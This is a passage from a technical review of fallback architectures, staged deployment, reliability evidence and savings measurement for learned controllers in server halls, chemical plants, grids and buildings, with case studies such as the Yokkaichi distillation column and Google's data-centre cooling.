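The thresholds must be based on the fastest warming that can occur. If busy servers could warm the hall by 0.7 °C a minute, the two thresholds would fall to 22.1 and 18.6 °C. A shield can raise them. If it guaranteed that half of the necessary cooling kept running, the hall would warm by only 0.25 °C a minute, and the threshold with fast checks would be about 25.3 °C. However, a chiller can trip and remove that cooling regardless of which actions the shield allows.

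The threshold also depends on which limit matters. Sha and colleagues distinguish operational states from mishap states, in which damage or injury occurs, and call the states between them hazardous. A monitor that checked every 5 minutes and switched at 27 °C would let this hall reach 33 °C. That exceeds the operating limit, but it avoids a shutdown if the servers shut down at 35 °C. Engineers who accept briefly exceeding the operating limit can therefore let the learned controller run up to a higher temperature before switching.

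*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to a detailed real-time simulation of a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, with the original droop controller as the fallback. The monitor used a barrier function to predict whether the next command would take the network out of the recoverable region. It also narrowed the permitted range of each measurement by the maximum amount that measurement could change in one control period.

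To test the monitor, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the existing controller at 0.4921 kV on average, 0.46% below the limit of 0.4944 kV. The switch came about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. This margin is small but reasonable, because the monitor's model differed from the detailed simulation by at most 0.08% in that configuration. On a real network the model error would probably be larger, so the monitor would need to switch earlier.

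In a separate test, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. The monitor did not intervene in any of these runs.

### When nobody has verified the fallback

The original Simplex design needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe. Few existing controllers in buildings and process plants meet that standard, because they are often long lists of if-then rules, which are hard to analyse even when operators trust them.

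*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks while the system runs (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems). At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller adds the commands that should follow it. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the simulated system stays within its limits, the monitor stores the sequence and sends its first command to the equipment. If the simulated system exceeds its limits, the simulation takes too long, or either controller fails to respond, the monitor continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

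Suppose the learned controller in the server hall acts every 5 minutes and there is no sensor delay. At 21 °C it proposes 5 minutes without cooling. The fallback would then need another 6 minutes, by which time the hall would reach 26.5 °C, so the monitor accepts. At 23.5 °C the controller proposes another 5 minutes without cooling, which would lead to 29 °C. The monitor rejects this and continues with the stored sequence, which restarts the cooling now and keeps the peak at 26.5 °C.

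The check depends on the proposed command, so it can be less cautious than a fixed threshold. If the temperature were 23.5 °C with half of the cooling running, and the learned controller proposed leaving it on, the temperature would peak at about 26.3 °C and the monitor would accept the command. The fixed threshold of 21 °C would already have triggered the fallback.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter keeps a backup plan much as black-box Simplex does, but it adjusts the learned command instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Black-box Simplex is therefore easier to use with old control code, which only has to run inside a simulator.

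The guarantee now depends on the simulator, which Mehmood and colleagues assume models the system accurately. If the system is uncertain, the monitor has to check every state it might reach, which can be slow. They tested the method on simulated robots and aircraft, whose physics is better known than the heat flows in an old building. The stored sequence must also keep the system safe forever, which in their version means ending with a command that can be safely repeated indefinitely. Full cooling probably meets this condition in a server hall, but a power grid has no such command because demand keeps changing.

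### Going back to the learned controller

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control once the monitor has switched to it, so one false alarm can end the learned controller's savings until a person intervenes. Phan and colleagues' neural Simplex can switch back to the learned controller automatically, and retrains it while the fallback is in control.

The condition for returning to the learned controller has to be stricter than the condition for staying with it. If the server hall switched to the fallback at 23.5 °C and back at 23.4 °C, it could change controllers every few minutes. Phan and colleagues suggest either waiting until the state is a set distance from the switching boundary, or simulating the learned controller for a number of steps and returning only if it wouldn't trigger the monitor again. If the hall returned at 22 °C, it would take at least 3 minutes to warm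 enough to switch again.

While the fallback runs, the learned controller continues in shadow mode. It proposes commands that don't reach the equipment, a simulator computes what each would have done, and the controller is trained on the results. Commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region get a large penalty. Damare and colleagues instead trained the controller on the fallback's real commands and their results. The benefit was comparable, and this method needs no simulator.

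Penalizing learned controllers for their bad commands proved essential. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways and tested them from 1,000 starting points. The controllers that were penalized for bad commands proposed no unrecoverable ones in the tests, while those trained on the safe commands that had replaced their bad ones still proposed an unrecoverable command in every test.

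Automatically retraining a learned controller and returning it to service is harder to justify in a building or plant than on a pendulum. The retrained controller differs from the one the engineers tested, and a broken sensor rather than bad learning may have caused the switch to the existing controller. A reasonable compromise is to return to the learned controller automatically after a brief loss of communication but require approval after a limit violation.

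### Why fast switching can be unstable

Two controllers that are each stable alone can make a plant unstable when they alternate. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list this danger in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* among the issues their own design has to address. The two-part plant from the discussion of blending is an example. Its existing controller removes any error in $x$ and turns an error in $y$ into one three times as large in $x$, while the learned controller does the reverse. Either one alone removes every error in two steps, but switching between them at every step can triple the error each time.

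If the two controllers alternate at every step, starting with the existing controller and with both errors at 1, the errors become 3 and 0, then 0 and 9, then 27 and 0, then 0 and 81. Each controller leaves an error that the other then triples. If each ran for at least two steps at a time, both errors would reach zero before the next switch.

This minimum running time is the dwell time. Jäger and colleagues give two ways to guarantee stability when a system switches between controllers. One is to show that the energy function of the active controller is lower at each switch. The other is to require a dwell time long enough for the energy to fall. Suppose that each controller reduces its own energy function at a rate $\alpha$, and that a switch from one function to the other can multiply the value by up to $\mu$. The dwell time $\tau$ must then satisfy

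$$\mu\,e^{-\alpha\tau}<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\alpha}$$

With $\mu=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$ per minute, each controller must run for about 14 minutes before the next switch. But a switch to the fallback for safety reasons can't be delayed. If the learned controller may have to be switched off at any moment, the fallback must run for about 28 minutes to offset both switches.

A correct Simplex monitor would stop the growing errors before they broke a limit, because it would leave the fallback in control near the edge of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues therefore say that the rule for returning control to the learned controller doesn't affect safety. The rule still affects wear, because frequent switching could start and stop chillers or keep moving valves, and the plant might never settle.

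### Handing over without a jump

Even a single switch can disturb the plant if the two controllers' commands differ. Bumpless transfer avoids a jump in the command by starting the incoming controller from the command already being applied.

The integral term of a PI loop is the usual cause of a jump. Suppose the learned controller keeps a room 1 °C warmer than the PI loop's setpoint, with the cooling valve 40% open. The idle PI loop's output also starts at 40%, but its error stays at 1 °C. If its integral term grows by 1 percentage point per minute for each degree of error, its output reaches 100% after an hour, and the valve opens fully as soon as the loop takes over.

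The remedy is to keep resetting the idle loop's integral term $I$ so that its output matches the actual command $u$:

$$I=u-K_p\,e$$

With $e=1$ °C (positive when the room is too warm) and $K_p=5$ points per degree, $I$ is 35. The valve stays at 40% when the PI loop takes over and then opens by about 1 point a minute. The same correction prevents the drop from 40% to 30% that can occur when someone switches off a residual controller.

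Higher-level rules need a similar adjustment. If the learned controller has two chillers running, the sequence of operations must start from two rather than from the number that the sequence itself last commanded. It also needs a record of how long each chiller has been on or off.

Sha and colleagues recommend that engineers replacing a component first run the new one without using its output, then switch to it once the output settles. If the switch fails, the system can return to the old component. Applying this to a fallback controller means computing its commands continuously, even while the learned controller is in use, which also lets operators compare the two sets of commands.

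A smooth handover can be the wrong choice in an emergency. If the server hall is overheating because the learned controller has nearly closed a valve, starting the existing controller from that valve position prolongs the overheating. A ramp that delays full cooling by 2 minutes lowers the temperature threshold for switching from 23.5 to 22.5 °C. Engineers can use a smooth handover for planned changes and a faster one for emergencies, or allow for the ramp when they set the threshold.

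### Losing the network or the learned controller

Many learned controllers run on a remote computer. If the connection fails, the equipment can keep following the last command. To detect this, the learned controller sends a message called a heartbeat at regular intervals, and the local controller switches to its own rules if several are missing. The heartbeat should confirm that the program has just computed a valid command from fresh measurements, because a computer can keep sending signals after its control program has frozen.

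The wait must suit the equipment. The 95 minutes in the USACE template are acceptable for an office schedule, but the server hall would overheat long before then. Even waiting for two missed five-minute messages would take 10 minutes. If the last command had turned off the cooling and nothing else were watching the temperature, the hall would have to be at or below 19 °C when the connection failed:

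$$27-0.5\,(10+6)=19\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The temperature monitor therefore belongs in the local controller, with its own connection to the sensors, so it can act on a rising temperature without waiting for the heartbeat. The heartbeat is still useful for catching faults that don't show up in the temperature, such as an old command that runs too many pumps.

Delays matter even when the connection works. In Damare and colleagues' tests, the neural network ran on a computer outside the campus. Each exchange took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control period, so every command arrived one period late.

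The fallback also has to keep working when a fault stops the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip but in isolated parts with separate operating systems. One part runs the neural network. The other, which is protected, runs the monitor and the fallback and handles the sensors and actuators. If the neural network misses a deadline or an attacker takes over its part of the chip, the protected part can disconnect the network. Isolation doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same faulty thermometer, so a plant may also need a second sensor.

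Where several learned controllers work together, switching one of them may not be enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one controller that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the destination controller's fallback sends the rover back to a charging station. Only the steering fallback is guaranteed to get it there on the remaining charge, so both controllers must switch together. A chiller plant and its air handlers could depend on each other similarly, if the plant's old rules were designed for air handlers that limit how much cold water they use.

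### Google's data centres

The best-known industrial example of these arrangements is the system DeepMind and Google built to cool Google's data centres. In 2016, they introduced a program that recommended settings for operators to apply, and Google (2016) announced that the program could cut cooling energy by up to 40%. Operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so the next version controlled the equipment directly.

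*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted the results of different combinations of actions. Among the combinations that met the safety constraints, the program chose the one predicted to use the least energy and sent the commands to the data centre.

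Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two checked actions in advance. The program discarded actions whose results it couldn't predict with confidence, and both the cloud program and the local control system checked the chosen action against their own constraints. Two others ran continuously: communication between the cloud and the site, and monitoring for broken constraints.

The other four concerned the handover. If the AI broke a constraint, the system automatically moved to a neutral state, and the transfer was gradual to avoid sudden changes. The site's ordinary rules remained available as a backup. Operators could override any action and leave AI control at any time, and those rules then took over.

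This covers most of what a fallback needs, but the article doesn't define the neutral state, give the switching thresholds or report how often the system fell back. It is therefore good evidence that a large company was willing to run such a system, but weaker evidence of how well the fallback worked.

At launch, cooling took 12% less energy per unit of heat removed than before AI control, and about nine months later the improvement was around 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data. But their graph shows an average over the previous twelve months. If the early averages included months before the launch, the figure would have risen as those months dropped out, even if the controller hadn't improved. They also compared the AI with past performance rather than with the old rules running in the same period. Gamble and Gao say they kept the AI within a narrow operating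 range, giving up some savings for safety.

Little published since then settles these questions. Electronics Cooling (2018), a trade publication, noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The detailed technical paper that followed, by Luo and colleagues, covers the two commercial plants in the BCOOLER trials, not the data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out predictive control. The 2018 description does resemble predictive control with a learned model, since the program predicts the results of many actions and picks the best. The lessons about fallbacks apply to either method.

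### What counts as a safe resting state

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a safe sequence for a car can end with the car stopped at the side of the road, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in circles until a person can help. Buildings, process plants and grids also differ in whether a safe sequence can end in a stop.

An office can run on the old rules indefinitely, and switching to them late mostly causes discomfort. A server hall in the same building can overheat in minutes, so it needs a fallback that supplies cooling rather than turning equipment off.

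A process plant often has a safe shutdown state, but reaching it can be slow and expensive. Closing the feed to a reactor doesn't remove the heat already in it, so cooling must continue. Operators can hold some equipment in an intermediate state. A distillation column, for example, can return all its condensed vapour to the column and make no product until operators are ready to resume production. A fallback that moves the plant to such a state avoids a full shutdown, while the safety instrumented system can still force one.

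A grid can't just stop, because customers keep using power and generation has to match demand from moment to moment. A single solar inverter can disconnect safely, but if thousands did so at once, the grid would lose power it needs. Holding the last command is safe only until demand or sunshine changes. The fallback therefore has to be a working controller, such as a droop or volt-var curve, which needs no communication network. These curves keep frequency and voltage near their targets for a while, but operators still need a conventional dispatch program with current data to plan which generators should run an hour later.

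## Handing over authority in stages

A shield and a fallback limit the harm a learned controller can do, but both depend on models and tests that may be wrong. Engineers can reduce the remaining risk by handing over authority gradually. The learned controller first runs in a simulator, then alongside the existing controller without affecting the equipment. Next it advises operators, and then it controls the equipment, at first within narrow limits and later within wider ones.

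### What each stage can reveal

A simulator is the only place to safely test a learned controller against a failed pump, a stuck sensor or the hottest day in twenty years. To pass, the learned controller should stay within the limits in such cases and outperform the existing controller in the same simulator by more than the simulator's error.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the learned controller computes commands from live measurements while the existing controller runs the plant. A few weeks in this mode will expose missing data, crashes, late commands and proposals that the shield would have blocked. It can't show how the plant would have responded to the learned controller's commands. For example, if the learned controller proposes chilled water at 8 °C while the plant runs at 7 °C, operators don't find out whether the rooms would have become too warm.

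When operators enter the recommendations by hand, the plant does respond to them. But operators skip the ones they distrust, so good results at this stage are partly due to the operators' judgment. Engineers should therefore study the rejected recommendations as closely as the results. This stage also suits only slow decisions, because a person can enter a valve position every 15 minutes but can't adjust an inverter several times a second.

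In closed-loop control, the controller sends commands to the equipment without a person's approval. Narrow limits keep it close to familiar operation. For example, it might be allowed to move a chilled water setpoint only between 6.5 and 7.5 °C where the old rule uses 7 °C. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a drawback of narrow limits at a factory where engineers allowed an RL controller only a set of fixed setpoint values. Operation was more stable, but the controller had less room to optimise. Operators should also switch to the fallback on purpose during this stage, because a run without problems never tests it.

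Before widening the limits, engineers need a good record that includes difficult conditions such as hot weather, high load or a change of raw material. Widening one limit at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

The learned controller should return to an earlier stage after a broken limit, frequent corrections by the shield or repeated overrides by operators. How far back it goes depends on the cause. If engineers have replaced a heat exchanger, a few weeks of silent running may be enough to check that the controller's predictions still hold. A retrained controller should be treated as new and start again in the simulator. If the fallback fails a test, the learned controller should lose its closed-loop authority, even if its own record is perfect.

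### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, took a learned controller through most of these stages. At its Yokkaichi plant, a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

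Much of the process already ran automatically. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff had also tried to automate these two valves, with both the distributed control system and advanced process control, but had not succeeded. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a September 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, explains that the company deliberately left alone the PID and advanced process control loops that worked well. The company wanted a task that still needed frequent operator action, had a clear objective and useful data, and affected energy use and quality.

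Improving such a loop offered more to gain than improving one that already worked. Its operators also knew how to run it by hand, so they could judge the recommendations and take over. But the plant had no automatic controller for these valves to serve as a fallback or a standard of comparison. The fallback was the operators, together with the plant's alarms and interlocks.

Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, started the project with the plant in August 2020. Its engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller there with FKDPP, an RL algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), the engineers then used past operating data to check whether control was stable and how the controller responded to problems. Using live data, they also checked product quality and whether veteran operators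 were satisfied with the controller's instructions. When they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they trained it further.

For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. This was a third of the whole 18-month project.

The controller set the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation. They never took over, and the column made no off-spec product.

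But a member of the production team told Yokogawa that nervous operators phoned several times during the five weeks to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The lack of takeovers therefore reflects what the operators were told on those calls as well as the controller's performance. Operators who phone first may also take longer to intervene than a written procedure allows for.

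After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The company formally adopted it in March 2023. Control Global reports that it has been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. It keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and the staff would like to reach 2%.

The reported saving is about 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), this is 40% of the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be much less than 40% of the column's total steam use. The figure comes from ENEOS Materials and from Yokogawa, which sells the system, and neither company's account includes an explanation of how it allowed for changes in weather or throughput.

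The comparison with manual control also doesn't show how a learned controller would perform against a good automatic one. Any automatic controller can adjust two valves together and more often than every 15 minutes. The plant's failed attempts with conventional methods suggest that the task was hard for those methods, but nobody has described the attempts in enough detail to judge whether a better-designed MPC controller would have worked.

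### Other process plants

ENEOS Corporation, an oil refiner in the same group, works with a different supplier, the AI company Preferred Networks. They began with a two-day trial, announced in 2021, on a butadiene extraction unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, and then ran repeated tests. Continuous operation with nine valves started in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks (2023).

A year later they moved to a crude oil distillation unit, where the system monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves, according to ENEOS (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation. The companies report better stability and efficiency than under manual operation but give no figures, and they don't say whether the system uses RL.

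At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several RL controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports that engineers introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the RL controllers controlled the core of the process. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

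Some systems stay at the recommendation stage. Evonik, a German chemical company, trained models on more than a million simulated operating states of its plants. A dashboard recommends how to run the separation of 1-butene, and the operators decide. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Where operators can keep up with the recommendations and follow most of them, closed-loop control might save little more.

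Suppliers report further cases. In *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, Tan (2026) presents three from refining and chemicals on behalf of the software company Imubit. *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Chemical Processing, 2025) mentions uses of Yokogawa's algorithm in steam management and food fermentation. These accounts show that plants use learned controllers in closed loop, but not how often such projects succeed, because suppliers have little reason to publicise those that never got beyond simulation.

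### What a clean run proves

Suppose that every day has the same chance $p$ of a failure and that the days are independent. The chance of $n$ days without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For the 35 days at Yokkaichi, the bound is 8.2% a day, or about one failure in 12 days. Four years without a failure would lower it to about one in 16 months. The controller may fail far less often than the bound, but one that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure.

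Showing that failures occur no more than once in ten years on average would take about thirty years of running without a failure. A failure-free run can therefore support a claim about off-spec product but not about explosions, for which a plant has to rely on its interlocks and safety instrumented system.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. For the 35 days, ENEOS Materials reported no manual takeovers and no off-spec product. For the four years, it reported no model-related problems, which is a looser standard because someone has to decide whether the model caused a problem.

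It is also unclear whether the same controller ran throughout. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, but its later account describes a new version that started in April 2022 and mentions work on another. If a new version had started a year ago, its own record would support only an upper bound of about one failure every four months.

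Days in a plant differ from one another, and they are not independent. The 35 days fell in winter, so they provide no evidence about summer. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that failures can also cluster. Bad weather may cause failures several days in a row, or one error may leave the software in a state that causes more errors. If the controller either copes with a whole week or fails on every day of it, the 35 days amount to five trials, and it could fail on up to 45% of days instead of 8%.

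Salako and Zhao find that, under some assumptions, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A system whose failures come in long spells can run without failure for months before the first spell, so a perfect record doesn't rule out such a system. A few isolated failures are evidence that the system's failures don't cluster.

Under the simple assumptions, a single failure would lengthen the run needed to establish the 8.2% bound from 35 days to 56.

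### How far a good record reaches

Plant managers rarely need to know a long-run failure rate. They have to decide whether to let the controller run for another month. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, developed a method for this kind of decision, using self-driving vehicles as their example. It starts from $P$, the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause a failure. After a clean run of length $T$, the chance of a further clean period $kT$ is at least the smallest value of

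$$\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

where $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first run. If $x$ is close to 0, the fault would almost certainly have shown itself already. If it is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it probably won't matter soon. The worst case is in between. With $P=0.82$ and $k=1$, it is at about $x=0.48$, and the result is 95%.

After 35 clean days, an engineer who had given the controller a 50% chance of being free of such faults could be 95% confident that the next 7 days would also be clean. A starting confidence of 82% extends this "confidence horizon" to 35 days, and 92% extends it to 175. The engineer has to base the starting confidence on the earlier stages, and it is hard to justify for a learned controller. Bishop and colleagues consider their method most suitable for machines with a limited task in a controlled setting, such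 as a self-moving crane in a factory. A column with two valves fits that description better than a power grid does.

The horizon is an amount of operation, so running more controllers uses it up faster. If the company installed the same controller on five identical columns, they would use up 175 days of operation in 35 days. If a fleet grows at a constant rate from the start, the horizon in calendar time is $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times the period already completed. With $k=5$, a clean year then covers about the next 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to new aircraft. The first approval needs enough confidence only for a small fleet over about six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

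Widening a controller's limits is harder to justify, because it takes the plant into conditions that the record doesn't cover. In a numerical example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines 200 failure-free scenarios in new conditions with up to 1,000 in the old ones. The old scenarios raise confidence only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and each additional one helps less. The new conditions were milder than the old ones, with 9% adverse scenarios instead of 14%. Wider limits usually make a controller's task harder, so a record from within the old limits should count for less than the old scenarios do in this example.

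### Deciding before the plant takes the risk

Showing that a controller runs safely on the plant requires first exposing the plant to the risk that it fails. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for approving a trained controller while it is still in the simulator. Engineers first write a contract that specifies the conditions the controller must handle, the highest acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon$, a limit $\alpha$ on wrongful approvals, and a fallback such as PID or MPC. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 5% and $\alpha$ was 10%.

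A search program then runs the controller in simulation with different amounts of sensor noise, delay and drift. It concentrates on conditions that are likely under the contract and close to the border between success and failure. Each run gets a score that combines broken limits, the worst outcomes and recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure, so a run can break a limit briefly and still pass. A neural network uses these results to compute a risk estimate $\hat p$ between 0 and 1.

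The network can be wrong, so the method adds a margin $q$. It takes 500 other controllers that the researchers have already tested and classed as safe or unsafe, where unsafe means failing in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios. Each safe controller gets an error of zero and each unsafe one an error of $1-\hat p$. The margin is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. The decision is then

$$\begin{cases}\text{deploy} & \text{if } \hat p+q\le\varepsilon\\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } \hat p>\varepsilon\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

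With a margin of 0.02, for example, the test approves a controller whose estimated risk is 0.02, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.08. When it abstains, the plant runs on the fallback.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. It gave a definite answer for 88.6% of the controllers. When the researchers adjusted each method to answer for 85%, the gap narrowed, with 4.8% of approved controllers unsafe for their method and 7.2% for a different alternative.

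The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits the chance that a controller is both approved and unsafe:

$$\Pr[\text{approved and unsafe}]\le\alpha$$

Suppose the test approves 20 of 100 controllers, and 10 of those 20 are unsafe. Only 10% of the 100 are both approved and unsafe, so the guarantee holds, yet half of the approved controllers are unsafe. The guarantee limits the unsafe share among approved controllers only to $\alpha$ divided by the share approved. If 8% of all candidates were unsafe, even a rule that approved every candidate would satisfy it. The 4.4% is therefore a measurement from two simulated plants, and the guarantee doesn't ensure the same rate elsewhere.

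The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same process as the 500 used to set the margin. Engineers often train many controllers and submit the one that looks best, which Jang and colleagues list as one of the things that break this assumption. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if the researchers kept updating the margin.

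Abstaining can also be unsafe. By the same measure, the failure rate was 22.3% for PID and 11.2% for a cautious form of MPC, and the fallback in these experiments was a version of that MPC with tighter limits. An existing controller needs testing under the same simulated conditions before anyone relies on it as the safe choice. Because the results depend on the simulator's accuracy, Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the real plant and adding a period of shadow mode.

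## Measuring the gain over the existing controller

A learned controller can pass every safety stage and still save nothing. To measure its saving, engineers have to estimate how much energy the existing controller would have used in the same hours. The weather and the number of people in a building can change energy use far more than a better controller does, so a comparison that doesn't account for them can greatly overstate or understate the saving.

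### Comparing two controllers on one site

Two identical buildings side by side would give the cleanest comparison, but such pairs are rare. The next best option is to alternate the controllers in one building. Luo and colleagues did this daily for BCOOLER, so both controllers ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every weekday once a fortnight. Comparisons with the past, such as Google's, or with manual operation, such as the one behind the steam saving at Yokkaichi, don't balance weather and weekdays in this way.

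Alternating the controllers doesn't make conditions equal, so Luo and colleagues also matched hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They then averaged the differences, weighting each set of conditions by the time spent in it.

Suppose a plant's rules use 100 kW in mild hours and 300 kW in hot ones, and a learned controller uses 5% less in both. By chance, the rules run for 60 mild and 40 hot hours, while the learned controller runs for 80 mild and 20 hot hours. Average power is 180 kW under the rules and 133 kW under the learned controller, an apparent saving of 26%. Comparing the controllers separately in mild and hot hours gives the correct saving of 5%.

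Matching on cooling load suits a chiller plant, where the controller determines how to supply the cooling but not how much the building needs. A controller that changes room temperatures also changes the load, so matching on load would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

Each controller also leaves the building in a state that affects the next controller's results. Discarding the two hours after each handover, as in the BCOOLER trials, may be enough for a chiller plant, but walls and floors can take days to settle. If a learned controller lets rooms cool by a degree in winter, the walls lose stored heat, which the existing controller then has to replace. Trials that change room temperatures need longer turns, perhaps a week or more for each controller, although the weather will then differ more between turns.

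The length of the trial determines how small a saving it can detect. Suppose that daily energy use, after adjustment for weather, still varies with a standard deviation of 10%, and that the days are independent. With $n$ days for each controller, the standard error of the saving is about

$$10\%\times\sqrt{2/n}$$

Alternating the two controllers daily for two weeks gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, so a measured saving of 9% could easily be chance. Alternating them for three months reduces the standard error to 2.1 points, which makes a 9% saving very unlikely to be chance.

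Any controller can save energy by heating or cooling less. A fair trial therefore holds both controllers to the same temperatures, or reports the difference in comfort next to the saving.

The existing controller should also be well tuned before the trial starts, as Trane's rules were. Luo and colleagues expect BCOOLER to save more in an average plant, and it probably would, but the extra saving would come from fixing bad rules, which doesn't require learning. An owner who wants to know what learning adds needs energy figures for the old rules before and after tuning, and for the learned controller.

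Even a careful comparison may not show what caused a saving. BCOOLER's saving grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement may have contributed. To separate these causes, they would have had to run old and new versions of BCOOLER side by side for long periods.

### Savings in 206 field tests

In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed every peer-reviewed field test of MPC or RL for heating and cooling that they knew of. They found 206 tests in 104 papers, and judged that 71% of the papers used protocols that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They looked at whether researchers measured or simulated the existing controller's energy use, whether they controlled a whole building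 or part of one, and whether the test lasted at least a week.

The table gives average energy savings, with longer tests counting for more. Each row includes only tests that passed the check in the row above.

| Choice of protocol | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline / simulated baseline | 23% / 34% | 17% / 23% |
| Whole building / part of a building | 23% / 25% | 13% / 27% |
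| At least seven days / under seven days | 22% / 57% | 15% / 41% |

The less reliable choice gave the larger saving in every comparison, and Khabbazi and colleagues offer a likely reason for each result. Simulated baselines have errors about as large as the 10–20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also tune the baseline models by hand, so they can easily favour the new controller without meaning to.

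When a learned controller runs only part of a building, heat can flow in from the rest. If the controller lets one office cool down, for example, the offices next door lose heat to that office and need more heating. A trial that meters only the one office doesn't count the extra heating.

Short tests credit the new controller with heat that was stored under the old one. Suppose a house stores 6.5 kWh of heat per degree, and its heat pump uses 56 kWh of electricity a day and delivers 2.5 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity. Letting the house cool by 1 °C gives a one-time saving of 2.6 kWh of electricity, which is nearly 5% of a day's use but less than 0.2% of a month's.

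The evidence for these biases is uneven. The difference between whole and partial control in commercial buildings is statistically significant, but the short-test averages come from only four tests in homes and four in commercial buildings, too few for a significance test.

Fifty-three tests passed all three checks. The average cost saving was 16% in homes (12 tests) and 13% in commercial buildings (6 tests). These are the best available summary figures, but they come from few tests because most trials reported energy rather than cost. Individual results ranged from 1.3% to 39%. The averages also describe mainly MPC, since only 23 of the original 206 tests used RL.

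Several trials of controllers trained on an existing controller's records would fail these checks. Gnu-RL ran in only one conference room, the four offline methods ran in three rooms each, and the 2024 Swiss office trial used a simulated baseline. The BCOOLER trials pass all three checks.

Only 13 of the 104 papers discussed the cost or difficulty of deployment. One commercial MPC project took 239 person-days, including 79 for developing and integrating the model. At an assumed $1,000 a day, that is $239,000. A building that spent $184,000 a year on energy would need ten years to recover that from a 13% saving. Some of the work would not have to be repeated in a second building. Another project spent $975 on control hardware and recovered it in 13 heating months. It spent a further $7,330 on instruments, mostly to measure the result for research.

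### An occupied house in Indiana

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports month-long trials of both methods in a 208 m² 1920s house in West Lafayette. A heat pump warms the house, with a less efficient electric heater as backup. In the existing setup, the occupants set the thermostat, and its built-in PID logic ran the equipment.

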